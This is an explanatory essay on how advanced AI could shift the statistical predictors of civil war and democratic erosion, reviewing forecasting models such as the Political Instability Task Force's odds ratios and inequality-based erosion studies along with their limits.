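# How Advanced AI Affects the Known Predictors of Democratic Breakdown and Civil Conflict

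## What counts as a structural predictor, and how AI could change one

Structural predictors of political instability are measurable conditions of a country, most of them slow to change, that raise or lower its statistical risk of civil war or of losing its democracy. Examples include poverty, elections that are competitive but not fully fair, politics firmly divided into hostile blocs, and wars in neighbouring countries. Political scientists find them by comparing countries that fell into crisis with similar countries that stayed stable, using data from a few years before the crisis began. Predictors differ from triggers, such as an assassination or a disputed vote count, which can start a crisis but do not appear in a country's statistics beforehand.

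Artificial intelligence could alter several of these conditions within the same few years. As of late 2026, the leading AI systems can write software, converse fluently, sift large amounts of text and video, and complete multi-step tasks with little supervision. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI now selects news for readers, moderates online discussion, helps governments allocate resources, and increasingly advises courts, public offices and electoral bodies.

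Whether AI makes civil war or democratic breakdown more likely is a narrower question than whether it is good or bad for politics. AI might worsen one predictor by widening a country's inequality and ease another by speeding up its growth, but it would have little effect on a third, war in a neighboring country. Sorting out these effects starts with definitions, because the counts of wars and failed democracies depend heavily on them.

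### Civil war, breakdown and erosion

Most definitions of civil war use a death count. One of the best-known forecasting models comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded group of academics. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, task force members Goldstone, Bates and colleagues classified a conflict as a civil war if fighting that involved state forces killed at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year. They dated the war's start to the first year with at least 100 deaths and considered it over after three consecutive years below that number.

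The task force also recorded adverse regime changes, meaning sudden, large shifts from democratic towards authoritarian rule, or the collapse of central authority. A shift towards authoritarian rule counts if a country falls six or more points within three years on Polity, a 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy. Somalia's collapse in the early 1990s and the Iranian revolution of 1979 both count, but Czechoslovakia's negotiated separation in 1993 does not. Civil war and regime change can happen together, but many governments have survived long civil wars, and many coups have ended democracies with little bloodshed. Genocides and other mass killings by the state complete the task force's list of what counts as instability. An episode's onset is the year it begins.

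Democratic breakdown is the end of a democracy, whether soldiers end it in a coup or an elected leader removes real competition. Democratic erosion, which many scholars call backsliding, is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, legislatures and the press by an elected government, and it may stop short of breakdown. The Polity test can miss slow erosion, because a decade-long decline may never reach six points in any three years.

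The V-Dem Institute, which scores democracy from the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts, has a method that suits slow declines better. Its annual *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) records an episode when yearly moves of more than 0.01 in a country's electoral democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, add up to more than 0.1. It dates the episode from the year the change began. By this dating, Hungary's decline started after 2009, and the country stopped being a democracy in 2018.

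### Democracies and armed conflicts in the 2026 reports

Nord and colleagues counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Of the democracies, 31 were liberal, meaning that courts and legislatures check the executive's power, and 56 were electoral, with free elections but weaker checks. Measurement error could put some countries on either side of the line between democracy and autocracy, so the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

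They also found 44 countries moving away from democracy, somewhat below the record of 50 in 2021. Of these, 16 were already autocracies when the decline began and have become more repressive. The other 28 started as democracies; 15 have broken down, recently including Georgia and Mexico, and 13 are still democracies, including the United States. The report concludes that a democracy that begins to decline is more likely to fall than to survive, but 15 out of 28 is weak support for this. The list includes only unfinished episodes, so it omits South Korea, whose episode ended with its democracy intact. Also, eight of the 13 remaining democracies joined the list only this year or last, so some of them may yet fall.

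The International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance (International IDEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm, uses different indicators. Its *Global Democracy Report* (2026) found that 57 per cent of countries declined on at least one key indicator between 2020 and 2025, and that 2025 was the eleventh consecutive year in which more countries declined than improved. Yet its *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026) found no change in 81 per cent of all readings across every indicator and country. These figures are compatible because, with around 30 indicators, a country has many chances to decline on at least one.

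In the preface to that second publication, the organisation's secretary-general, Kevin Casas-Zamora, lists more powerful algorithms among the forces reshaping the world, along with inequality, polarised politics and the rupture of the international order. He writes that these forces are so far "aggravating, not transforming" democracy's old struggles. He is judging them together, and nobody can determine AI's contribution from the indicators.

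Armed conflict has grown over the same period. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026) recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its series began in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. The other 57 were between governments and rebels within a country, according to WNYC's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows*. Thirteen of the 65 reached 1,000 battle deaths within the year, the programme's threshold for a war. Uppsala's researchers estimate that organised violence killed about 244,600 people. Rustad (2026) gives a figure of more than 255,000 in *Conflict trends*, a Peace Research Institute Oslo paper that uses the Uppsala data, and places the 65 conflicts in 35 countries.

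These totals are a poor guide to what the predictors are supposed to forecast. They include every ongoing conflict, some of them decades old, whereas the models forecast new onsets. Russia's war in Ukraine also accounted for about 62 per cent of all battle deaths in 2025, and it is a war between states, which models of civil war don't cover.

### Why a predictor need not be a cause

Conflicts and declining democracies have both become more common since about 2010. In his International IDEA commentary *Democratic decline and conflict* (2026), Alexander Hudson notes that conflicts also multiplied in the 1990s, when democracy was advancing. He thinks the link between large changes in democracy and conflict is too strong to dismiss as chance. Even so, something else could cause both, rather than one causing the other. The break-up of the Soviet Union, for example, brought new elections and new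 wars in the same few years.

Infant mortality is the clearest case of the difficulty. Goldstone and colleagues found that a country's infant mortality rate helps to forecast civil wars and adverse regime changes two years ahead. The rate is high where families are poor and the government cannot provide clean water, clinics and vaccines, so it reflects both poverty and weak government. Hardly anyone thinks that infant deaths themselves start wars. Their other results fit this reading. Income per head, a strong predictor in earlier models, lost its statistical significance when they added it to a model that already contained infant mortality. Their summary of what keeps countries stable lists "high income", although their model includes infant mortality and not income. They also state that "prediction is not the same as explanation".

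Infant mortality can fall while the poverty and weak state associated with it remain. Suppose AI tools for midwives halved infant deaths in a poor country whose economy and administration stayed the same. The country's forecast risk of war would drop sharply, but its real risk might barely change, because the country would still be poor and its state weak. If AI instead raised incomes and tax revenue, infant mortality would fall as a by-product, and the lower forecast would be credible.

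### Three ways AI could matter

Forecasting models of this family are weighted sums. In simplified form:

log-odds of onset = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The odds are the chance that instability begins divided by the chance that it does not. Each x is a country's value on one predictor, each b is the weight researchers have estimated for that predictor from past cases, and a is a constant. AI could affect the sum in three places.

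AI could change a predictor's value. If firms replace many office workers with AI and the gains go to the firms' owners, income inequality rises, and the country takes on whatever extra risk went with that level of inequality in the past. AI could also improve a value, for instance by making a poor country richer.

AI could change how much weight a predictor should carry. Goldstone and colleagues define a partial democracy as one that chooses its leader in competitive elections, but where either the voting is partly unfair, or politics is closed to some groups or lacks settled parties and rules for taking part. International IDEA finds that the risk of conflict is highest in this middle range, between full autocracy and consolidated democracy. If AI let such a government track its opponents' messages and movements, its regime type would be the same, but rebels might find it harder to organise,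 and the government might slide into autocracy more easily. The old weight on partial democracy would then be too high for predicting civil war and too low for predicting democratic breakdown.

The predictors' weights have shifted before, for reasons unrelated to AI. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) re-ran the task force's model and found that its accuracy varied considerably over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the period on which the original researchers had tested it, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which occurred in autocracies, do not fully explain the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the drivers of instability change over time. So if the models perform badly on the 2020s, that alone will not be evidence of an effect of AI.

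Lastly, AI could add a cause that the models don't include. A ruler who could run the police, the army and the tax office largely with AI systems would need the cooperation of far fewer people. No government had that option between 1955 and 2003, the period of the task force's data, so those cases can't be used to estimate its weight.

Old statistics are most useful when AI changes only a predictor's value, because researchers can measure the new value and apply the old weight. A changed weight or a cause missing from the model would make the forecast wrong without warning.

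### What each kind of evidence can show

Wars and democratic breakdowns are too rare for researchers to measure AI's effect on them directly yet. Goldstone and colleagues found 141 episodes of instability in 49 years, or two to three onsets a year worldwide. At that rate, about ten would have begun in the four years since ChatGPT's release, far too few to separate AI's influence from other causes. So some researchers study how AI affects a predictor, and others study how that predictor affects the risk of war or breakdown.

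Cross-national statistics link predictors to wars and democratic breakdowns over decades and across most of the world, but they show only association, and nearly all the data predate modern AI. Studies of past economic shocks provide better evidence of causation, because a collapse in a crop's price hits some districts and spares others for reasons that have little to do with local politics. Applying their findings to AI means assuming that job losses from AI would have similar effects. Data on wages, hiring and opinion provide evidence about AI itself, but these outcomes are far removed from violence. Experiments that randomly assign people to talk to a persuasive chatbot can show that it changed their minds, but the participants are volunteers and the studies usually cover a short period. Field studies of media and elections examine real voters but lack that experimental control. Data on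 surveillance show what governments do with the tools, but the governments most willing to repress may also be the most eager to buy them. Theorists can reason about situations without precedent, and experts can rate the entire chain from AI to war, but their conclusions are only as good as their assumptions or judgement.

To estimate how AI affects the risk of war through inequality, we can combine an estimate of how much AI raises inequality with an estimate of how much inequality raises the risk of war. This works only if inequality affects that risk as much in a country that has adopted AI as it did before.

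## Statistical models of civil war and instability

The weights in a forecasting formula come from regressions on past crises, so their reliability depends on the cases and comparisons used. The Task Force model and similar models estimate how much conditions in a country have mattered for its risk of instability. They have no variable for AI and cannot show whether AI changes those conditions.

### How the Task Force built its model

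Goldstone and colleagues counted 141 onsets of instability between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than 500,000 people, which was only 1.9 per cent of about 7,500 country-years (one country in one year). Always predicting no onset would therefore have been right 98 per cent of the time but missed every onset. To find what distinguished the rare cases, they used the case-control design that medical researchers use for rare cancers, which compares patients with similar healthy people.

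They set aside 24 onsets, most of them in newly independent countries, because they lacked reliable data from two years earlier. For each of the other 117, they randomly selected three countries from the same region that stayed stable around the same time. If a country in sub-Saharan Africa fell into civil war in 1969, its three controls were countries in that region without instability from at least 1965 to 1971, and the data for all four came from 1967. The two-year gap gives forecasters some warning and makes it less likely that the predictors merely reflect the start of the fighting. They repeated the selection twice with new controls and got nearly the same results.

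The statistical method, conditional logistic regression, compares each onset only with its own three controls. Anything the four countries share, such as the end of the Cold War, therefore cannot explain why one of them collapsed. For the same reason, the design could not detect the effect of chatbots or cheap surveillance software if they reached every country in a region in the same year.

Goldstone and colleagues tested many variables and kept the four that helped to separate onsets from stable controls: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in four or more neighbouring states, and state discrimination against at least one minority. With a cut-off that balanced missed crises against false alarms, the model correctly classified 80.3 per cent of onsets and 81.8 per cent of controls. Neural networks trained on the same problem did not do substantially better.

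Income per head, economic growth, inflation, the Gini coefficient of inequality, the share of young people in the population and several measures of ethnic diversity were all insignificant once the model included the four variables it retained. Most of the economic quantities that AI seems likely to change are on that list. Their insignificance does not rule out a risk from AI's economic effects, because a regression with 117 onsets can miss a moderate effect, and a slump could still raise the risk indirectly by making a country's politics factional.

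### The odds ratios

Goldstone and colleagues divide regime type into five categories using two Polity scores, one for how a country chooses its chief executive and one for how freely people can compete in politics. Full autocracies, such as North Korea and Saudi Arabia, have neither real contests for power nor open participation. Partial autocracies have one but not the other. Singapore, for example, holds elections but tightly controls participation. Partial democracies, such as Albania at the time, fall short of full democracy on fairness or openness, and they form two categories depending on whether their politics are factional.

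The table gives the odds ratios that Goldstone and colleagues estimated, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. If an interval includes 1, the data are consistent with no difference in odds. The ratios for regime type compare each type with full autocracy, and the ratio for infant mortality compares a country at the 75th percentile with one at the 25th.

| Predictor | All instability | Civil war | Adverse regime change |
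|---|---|---|---|
| Partial autocracy | 6.4 (2.5–16.0) | 7.0 (2.1–23.8) | 17.3 (3.2–94.0) |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | 6.2 (2.2–17.8) | 2.7 (0.6–12.4) | 13.2 (2.2–79.5) |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 36.9 (13.5–101) | 28.5 (6.9–118) | 157 (21.1–1,164) |
| Full democracy | 2.7 (0.7–10.2) | 1.7 (0.3–10.4) | 3.5 (0.4–29.5) |
| Infant mortality | 6.6 (2.9–14.9) | 4.2 (1.8–9.6) | 4.6 (1.3–16.0) |
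| Conflict in four or more neighbours | 22.0 (3.4–142) | 16.7 (3.4–83.0) | 1.1 (0.1–20.4) |
| State-led discrimination | 1.9 (1.1–3.5) | 3.2 (1.6–6.6) | 0.6 (0.2–2.0) |

Partial democracy with factionalism is by far the strongest predictor of instability. Full democracies and full autocracies do not differ reliably in their risk, which fits the view that a settled regime of either kind is hard to overturn. Discrimination predicts civil war but not regime change.

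Part of the ratio of 157 in the last column results from how the terms are defined. An adverse regime change usually means a fall of six points on the Polity scale, and full autocracies, the comparison group, are so near the bottom that they have almost no room to fall. A collapse or revolution in one would still count, but few other events would.

### What counts as factionalism

Polity's coders rate the competitiveness of political participation on a five-step scale from repressed to competitive. The middle score, 3, means factional politics, in which "parochial or ethnic-based political factions" regularly compete to favour their own members at the expense of any common agenda. Goldstone and colleagues cite Venezuela in the early 2000s and Thailand before its 2006 coup as examples of the mass confrontation that often accompanies factional politics.

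Monty Marshall, who worked on both Polity and the Task Force model, later re-examined every case with Benjamin Cole. Their *Societal-System Analytics and the Problem of Factionalism in Emerging (and Declining) Democracies* (2023) arranges political conflict in six steps: conventional politics, contentious politics, issue factionalism, polar factionalism, militancy and open warfare. A country gets the factional code at the fourth step, polar factionalism. By then the main camps have narrowed to about two, loyalty to the camp matters more than practical issues, and people who would otherwise have little in common have joined forces against the other side.

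They found such periods in 106 of 167 countries between 1955 and 2018, and nearly two-thirds of the periods led to an onset of instability. That share covers whole periods, which can last for years, so it is not an annual risk. A sizeable minority of countries got out of factional politics without a crisis.

Evidence that AI inflames public opinion may not count as evidence of the factionalism these models measure. If experiments showed that AI-written propaganda made voters angrier about immigration, that would be issue factionalism at most, and Goldstone and colleagues estimated no odds ratio for it. The code can also miss real divisions. Marshall and Cole argue that factions persist out of sight under a regime that represses all opposition, where Polity cannot record them. A country whose government used AI to silence its opponents might no longer be coded as factional, even though the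 hostility remained.

### From a 2 per cent risk to 11 per cent

Take a partial democracy without factionalism and suppose that its chance of an onset in a given year is 2 per cent, close to the average for all countries. Its politics then harden into two hostile blocs, and nothing else changes. Both of its odds ratios use full autocracy as the reference, so dividing one by the other gives the effect of factionalism alone:

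36.9 ÷ 6.2 ≈ 5.9

The odds of an onset were 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or 0.0204. Multiplying them by 5.9 gives 0.120, which converts back to a probability of 0.120 ÷ 1.120, or 0.107. The annual risk has risen from 2 per cent to about 11 per cent.

The calculation only illustrates the scale. The 2 per cent is an assumption, and the researchers warn that scores from this model are not actual risks. They picked three stable cases for every onset, so a quarter of their sample was heading for crisis. To rank real countries, they had to re-estimate the model and correct for the sampling.

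The 5.9 is also very uncertain. If the two estimates are independent, their published standard errors imply a range from roughly 1.4 to 25, which would put the new risk between 3 and 34 per cent. That probably overstates the uncertainty, because both estimates share a reference group. For civil war alone, the ratio changes a great deal with the sample. The figures in the table imply that factionalism multiplies the odds by about 11 (28.5 ÷ 2.7). When Goldstone and colleagues reran the model to compare it with a rival, using 64 of the same 65 civil wars and slightly fewer controls, the two ratios were 17.1 and 7.7, which implies a multiplier of only 2.2.

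Finally, the design compares different countries rather than following one country as its politics become more factional. Countries with factional politics may be at higher risk for reasons the model does not measure, such as a weak judiciary or memories of ethnic killing. If AI deepened factionalism in a country without those problems, the added risk could be much smaller than the model estimates.

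### Does the code already contain the violence?

The model's strongest finding depends on coders' judgement of how hostile a country's politics are, and some of that hostility is violent. *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War* (Vreeland 2008) cites an earlier Polity description of factional competition as "intense, hostile, and frequently violent", which added that extreme cases may involve rival governments and civil war. A variable defined this way would correlate with civil war even if institutions had no effect. Vreeland concluded that the well-known link between middle-range regimes and civil war was really a link between political violence and civil war, which is much less surprising.

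In reply, Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of civil violence and protest to their model. If the factional code had only been measuring unrest, its odds ratio should have dropped sharply. But neither the odds ratios for regime type nor the model's accuracy changed significantly. The researchers concluded that the danger comes from polarised relations among political elites under partly democratic institutions, whether or not there is violence yet.

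The reply makes it unlikely that the code is merely a count of riots, at least of the kind recorded in the reply's unrest measures, but it does not answer the part of the objection about hindsight. A coder who knows that a country fell apart in 1992 may judge its politics in 1990 to be more factional than a contemporary would have. Marshall and Cole's description of polar factionalism also includes terrorist campaigns and a heightened risk of riots and armed clashes, so some violence remains in the concept. The odds ratio is most safely read as applying to hostile politics that have often begun to turn violent, so survey evidence that AI makes citizens dislike the other party more would not justify using the full odds ratio of 5.9.

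### Income, state weakness and terrain

Earlier models of civil war gave economic conditions a much larger role. Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, studied 127 civil wars in 161 countries between 1945 and 1999. They found that $1,000 less in yearly income per head, in 1985 dollars, was associated with 41 per cent higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year. For an otherwise typical country, the chance of a war starting within a decade was 18 per cent at an income of $573, 11 per cent at $1,995 and 1 per cent at $9,505. Ethnic and religious diversity made no significant difference after controlling for income.

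Fearon and Laitin think poverty leads to war mainly because poor states are less able to suppress rebels, rather than because poverty makes people angry. Guerrilla war needs only a small number of committed fighters, and nearly every country has some with a grievance. Countries differ in whether the government has competent police, passable roads and an army that can tell rebels from villagers, and Fearon and Laitin treat income as a rough measure of that capacity. Their results for terrain fit the argument. A country that is about half mountainous had a 13.2 per cent chance of war over a decade, against 6.5 per cent for one without mountains.

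Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, found similar results with a different method. They divided 1960–99 into five-year periods and compared those in which a war broke out with those that stayed peaceful. Average income was $1,645 per head at the start of the war periods and $4,219 at the start of the peaceful ones. Low growth and low school enrolment among boys also predicted war. Each extra percentage point of annual growth cut the odds by about 11 per cent. They argue that young men with jobs, or the schooling to get them, are more expensive to recruit because they give up more by joining a rebel army. Economists call this the opportunity cost mechanism.

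The two explanations rest on much the same statistics but imply different effects from AI. AI could make a poor country richer while displacing young clerks and call-centre workers. If income protects countries by paying for police and administration, the country becomes safer, provided the government can tax the gains. If income protects them by giving young men something to lose, the country may become more dangerous even as its average income rises. Cross-national data cannot show which explanation is right, because wages, tax revenue and average income have mostly risen together. Studies of shocks to local incomes can separate the two explanations better.

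Collier and Hoeffler's most famous finding has held up less well. They estimated that the risk of war peaks when exports of primary commodities, such as oil, timber or coffee, reach about a third of national income, and suggested that rebels finance themselves by extortion. In *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War*, Fearon showed that making minor changes to the sample and recovering missing data undermine the result. The remaining effect is probably due to oil. Fearon and Laitin had argued that governments with oil money build weaker administrations because they have less need to collect taxes.

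Mountainous terrain was a weaker predictor in Collier and Hoeffler's regressions than in Fearon and Laitin's, and fell just short of statistical significance. It also did not help the Task Force predict when a stable country would collapse, because mountains do not change. AI might alter how much terrain matters, for example if software that searches drone and satellite images made rebel camps easier to find.

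Goldstone and colleagues tested their own variables and those of Fearon and Laitin on the same cases. Their model correctly identified 81.3 per cent of civil war onsets, compared with 68.8 per cent for Fearon and Laitin's variables. The comparison somewhat favoured Goldstone and colleagues, who had chosen their variables for forecasting accuracy on these same cases, whereas Fearon and Laitin had wanted to explain wars. Their model also still includes poverty indirectly, since infant mortality is partly a proxy for it.

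### Regimes in the middle

In 2001 Håvard Hegre and colleagues reported that the risk of civil war follows an inverted U, low in harsh autocracies and full democracies and highest in between. The usual explanation is that regimes in the middle are too open to crush opposition but too closed to satisfy it. Fearon and Laitin found a similar pattern, with odds about 68 per cent higher in middle-range regimes than in full autocracies. They interpreted a middle-range regime as another sign of weak government, reasoning that a ruler strong enough to become a complete autocrat would usually have done so.

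Their estimate depends partly on classifying periods of collapsed central government as middle-range regimes, and without that choice it falls just short of statistical significance. They also credit Hegre's team with spotting the coding problem seven years before Vreeland. Violence may lead coders to rate a democracy as less democratic and an autocracy as less autocratic, which pushes both towards the middle of the scale. *Democracy, Democratization, and Civil War*, which uses V-Dem's more detailed data, notes in its abstract that other scholars have challenged most of the important findings in this field.

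One way to defend the pattern is to attribute the risk to political change. *Changing lanes or stuck in the middle* examines whether these regimes are at risk because they are in transition. Fearon and Laitin's results give this some support: a shift of three or more points on the Polity scale within the previous three years raised the odds of civil war by 67 per cent, and a country's first two years of independence multiplied them by more than five. If change itself is dangerous, a democracy that slides quickly faces a risk that its Polity score at any one moment does not show. AI could then affect the risk through how fast it helps a government concentrate power, as well as through where the country ends up.

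### Why the Task Force model lost its accuracy

Goldstone and colleagues gave their model what looked like a demanding test. They imagined an analyst who ranked every country by risk at the end of 1994, then updated the weights with new data and ranked the countries again each year up to 2004. Of the 21 onsets of instability in that decade, 18 (85.7 per cent) occurred in countries that the model had placed in the top fifth, and 14 in countries in the top tenth.

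The model still gives many false alarms. The top fifth contained 251 country-years, and no crisis followed in 233 of them. A government that acted on every warning would have been right about one time in 14, or 7 per cent, which is much better than the average risk of under 2 per cent. That is about as much as a model with so few predictors can offer.

The decade from 1995 to 2004 was also the model's best, and Bowlsby and colleagues found that the model did relatively poorly afterwards. Luck may account for some of the decline, because a decade has only about 20 onsets, and correctly predicting two more or two fewer changes the share predicted by ten percentage points.

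The design of the original test may explain part of the decline. The imaginary analyst of 1994 had weights that came only from earlier years, but the researchers had chosen the four variables and the regime categories after studying data up to 2003, so the model was partly fitted to the outcomes it was tested on. The rest of the decline probably reflects a changing world, since Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in other teams' forecasts of armed conflict and nonviolent uprisings. Both explanations are reasons not to apply the 1955–2003 weights to the age of AI. The 5.9 in the worked example may have been too high even for the years it came from, and the true figure may have fallen since.

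### Later models

Researchers can no longer run the Task Force model as published because its data on state-led discrimination have not been updated since 2009. In *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021) built a replacement from public data that is regularly updated. They added predictors one at a time until the forecasts stopped improving, selecting regime type first, then infant mortality, then the number of years since the last episode of instability. The Task Force, using a different method, had also selected regime type and infant mortality among its four predictors.

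Surprisingly, the third predictor, a longer spell of stability, predicts a higher risk in this model. Baillie and colleagues suggest that this may be because a country that has just come through a crisis lacks the people and resources for another. Collier and Hoeffler had found that the risk of civil war falls the longer peace lasts. The outcomes differ, since Baillie and colleagues also count bloodless coups, but the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about treating predictors in a forecasting model as causes.

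They score their forecasts by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model catches more onsets with fewer false alarms. A model with no information would score about the same as the share of country-years with an onset, which was 0.02 for one-year forecasts. Their model averaged 0.108 in tests on 1975–99 and 0.078 on 2000–2015. They find it reassuring that the later score lies within the confidence interval for the earlier one. But that interval runs from 0.04 to 0.18, so the score could have fallen by more than half and still been inside it.

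Because they used all country-years, their results include probabilities as well as odds ratios, which gives a check on the worked example. For the Central African Republic in 2002, a factional partial democracy that fell into crisis the next year, the model gave a 30 per cent chance of instability within two years, with an interval of 20 to 43 per cent. With the same infant mortality and years of stability but no factionalism, it would have given 3 per cent. For Côte d'Ivoire in 2000, which they treat as an autocracy, the estimated risk was 10 per cent, mostly because of infant mortality. Factional politics would have raised it to 31 per cent. These increases are larger in percentage points than the worked example's rise from 2 to 11 per cent, but they cover two years and both countries were very poor.

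The data include no rich country with factional partial democracy, so any forecast for one, including the United States if its regime ever met the definition, would extrapolate beyond all known cases. Much of the concern about AI and democracy is about wealthy countries, for which these models are least useful.

Baillie and colleagues also asked how many years of history a model should learn from. Forecasts improved with up to about 16 or 17 years of data, but adding older data did not help. If AI changed the weight of a predictor, forecasters would have to choose between training on old data that no longer apply and training on too few new cases.

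Other forecasters have accepted more complex models in exchange for greater accuracy. ViEWS, a political violence early-warning system that Håvard Hegre and colleagues described in 2019, issues monthly forecasts for whole countries and for small areas within them. Baillie and colleagues acknowledge that the best models, which combine many others, are more accurate than theirs, but say policymakers find such forecasts hard to follow or trust. A system that learns from recent events could respond to a new danger sooner than a model based on regime type and infant mortality, but it would not necessarily identify the cause. If AI-driven unrest spread through a country, the forecast risk would rise because of the unrest, without necessarily showing that AI had contributed to it.

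### How long an AI effect would take to appear

A large effect of AI on instability could go unnoticed for years. Since 1955 there have been about three onsets of instability a year on average, or 15 in five years. If AI raised the rate by half, the expected number in five years would be 22 or 23.

If onsets occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average. For an average of 15 that is about 3.9, so 22 onsets is less than two standard deviations above the average. With no change in the underlying rate, the world would see 22 or more onsets in five years about one time in 20. Meeting the conventional 5 per cent threshold would require at least 23 onsets, and even if AI had raised the rate by half, the count would reach 23 only about half the time. A four-in-five chance of detecting the change would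 require about ten years of data, with 45 onsets expected instead of 30.

Detecting an effect of AI would be harder in practice than this calculation suggests. Onsets have become rarer: Goldstone and colleagues counted 35 in 1965–74 and 21 in 1995–2004. At two a year, a 50 per cent rise would mean 15 onsets in five years instead of ten, but 15 or more would occur by chance about one time in 12 even if the underlying rate had not changed. The fall between those two decades, which AI did not cause, was also proportionally as large as many plausible effects of AI. Even if onsets clearly rose in the late 2020s, researchers would have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of wars between states, debt crises and everything else that changed in the same years.

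## Statistical models of democratic erosion

Goldstone and colleagues built the Task Force model to forecast sudden crises, so it misses many elected leaders who weaken courts, parliaments and the press a little at a time. Researchers who study those leaders try to predict this gradual erosion instead. Wealth and long experience with democracy, which protected democracies well against coups, seem to protect them less against erosion.

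### Coups and takeovers by elected leaders

*Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) identifies who ended each failed democracy in several datasets. In Polity's data, which go back to the early 1800s, military coups ended 44 per cent of them, elected incumbents 49 per cent and foreign invaders most of the rest. In Freedom House's data, which start in 1972, incumbents ended 76 per cent. Treisman attributes the higher share to a sharp fall in coups and finds no historically unusual rate of takeovers by incumbents.

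A small group of officers can carry out a coup if everyone else obeys them. Political scientists have long argued that obedience is harder to get in a developed economy, where people are educated, well connected and able to organise against whoever seizes power. An elected leader who wants to control the courts and the press does not need troops, but he does need enough voters to elect him and keep supporting him while he removes the checks on his power. Anything that makes voters distrust established institutions, or fear the other party more than they fear a leader with too much power, should therefore matter more for erosion than for coups.

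### Income, age and economic crisis

An influential 2000 study by Adam Przeworski and his co-authors linked the survival of democracies to economic development, and later researchers have mostly agreed. Treisman found that, leaving aside foreign occupations, no democracy had ever failed at an income above about $26,000 per head or after lasting more than 52 years. He published the final version of his analysis as *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023).

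His survival models estimate the hazard, meaning the chance that a democracy fails in a given year if it has lasted until then. Under Polity's definition, doubling income per head cuts the hazard by about a third. Each extra percentage point of economic growth cuts it by about 8 per cent, so a fall from 2 per cent growth to a 3 per cent contraction raises it by roughly half. If AI caused a slump of that size, the increase would be greatest in poor, young democracies, where the hazard is already high.

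Treisman separated coups from takeovers by incumbents and found that higher income reduced the risk of both, though it reduced the risk of coups somewhat more. So wealth does seem to make elected leaders less likely to undermine democracy, at least to the point of ending it. Earlier breakdowns raised the risk of a coup much more than the risk of a takeover.

He also checked whether democracies had recently failed more often than the old pattern implied. His model, which used only income and state capacity and data up to 1999, predicted 22 breakdowns between 2000 and 2018 on Polity's definition, and 22 occurred. On V-Dem's definition, it predicted 19 and 40 occurred. A fuller model, with growth and measures of each democracy's fragility, raised the V-Dem prediction to 46, but he added those variables after seeing that the first prediction was too low. Whether the recent record is normal therefore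 depends a good deal on the definition of democracy.

None of this explains why wealth protects democracy, and the reason matters if AI changes how countries get rich. Berman (2026), in *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise*, points out that the theorists of the 1950s and 1960s never thought wealth alone was enough. They expected growth to produce a large middle class, social mobility and loyalties that crossed party lines, which they thought kept politics moderate. Oil states became rich without these changes. If AI raised national income while the middle class shrank, Treisman's coefficient on income might overstate how safe the country's democracy was.

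### Inequality as a predictor of erosion

Rau and Stokes (2025), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, tried to predict erosion whether or not the democracy eventually broke down. They identified cases using a procedure by the political scientist Melis Laebens. The country must start as a democracy that has had at least one peaceful change of government. V-Dem's experts score five indicators of whether courts and legislatures constrain the executive, such as the independence of the high court. Seven more indicators cover whether voters, journalists and civil society can do so, such as harassment of reporters and intimidation at elections. A country becomes a candidate if at least one indicator in each group has fallen significantly within five years. Laebens then examined each candidate and dropped those in which the decline did not come from an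 incumbent's attempt to gain more power.

"Significantly" here means at the 68 per cent level, a much looser standard than the usual 95. With twelve indicators, some will pass by chance, so the list depends heavily on Laebens's review of the cases.

The procedure gives 23 spells of erosion in 22 countries between 1995 and 2020, lasting nine years on average. Rau and Stokes ran a logit regression, a type of weighted sum that the Task Force also used, on 1,922 country-years from 92 countries. In the simplest version, the only predictor is the Gini coefficient after taxes and benefits. The predicted risk of erosion in a given year is 4 per cent for a country with Sweden's Gini (26.4), 8.4 per cent for one with that of the United States (38.4), and 31 per cent for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data.

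These percentages are the predicted chance that a country is undergoing erosion in a given year, whether or not the erosion began that year. A risk of 8.4 per cent means that a democracy with the same level of inequality as the United States would be eroding in about one year out of twelve.

Rau and Stokes then added other predictors:

- **Wealth.** Income per head had no visible effect until the model also allowed for the calendar year, and then its effect was only borderline. For a typical democracy, moving from the median to the 75th percentile of inequality raised the risk more than twice as much as falling from the median to the 25th percentile of income.
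- **Polarisation.** Countries whose partisans despise each other were likelier to erode. Inequality still mattered after the model took account of polarisation, so it probably works in other ways too, for instance by eroding trust in courts and elections.
- **Age of democracy.** Old democracies were no safer than young ones, with or without the United States in the data.
- **State capacity.** The quality of the bureaucracy had no reliable effect, though the researchers warn that their measure of it is crude.

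The sample may account for part of the result on age. It includes only countries that were already democracies in 1995 and excludes those that fell to coups. By 2010 every democracy in it was at least 15 years old, so the study provides little evidence about a democracy's first years, when earlier research found the risk of breakdown highest. Excluding coups probably also removes some poor democracies, and with them some of the evidence that wealth protects democracy.

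The polarisation result could suffer from the same hindsight problem as Polity's factional code, which is partly why Treisman chose not to use V-Dem's measure. Some of the scores are also hard to believe. V-Dem rated the United States in 2020 as more polarised than Rwanda in 1994 or Germany in 1932. Since V-Dem's experts supply both the polarisation scores and the indicators of erosion, a gloomy view of a country could worsen its scores on both.

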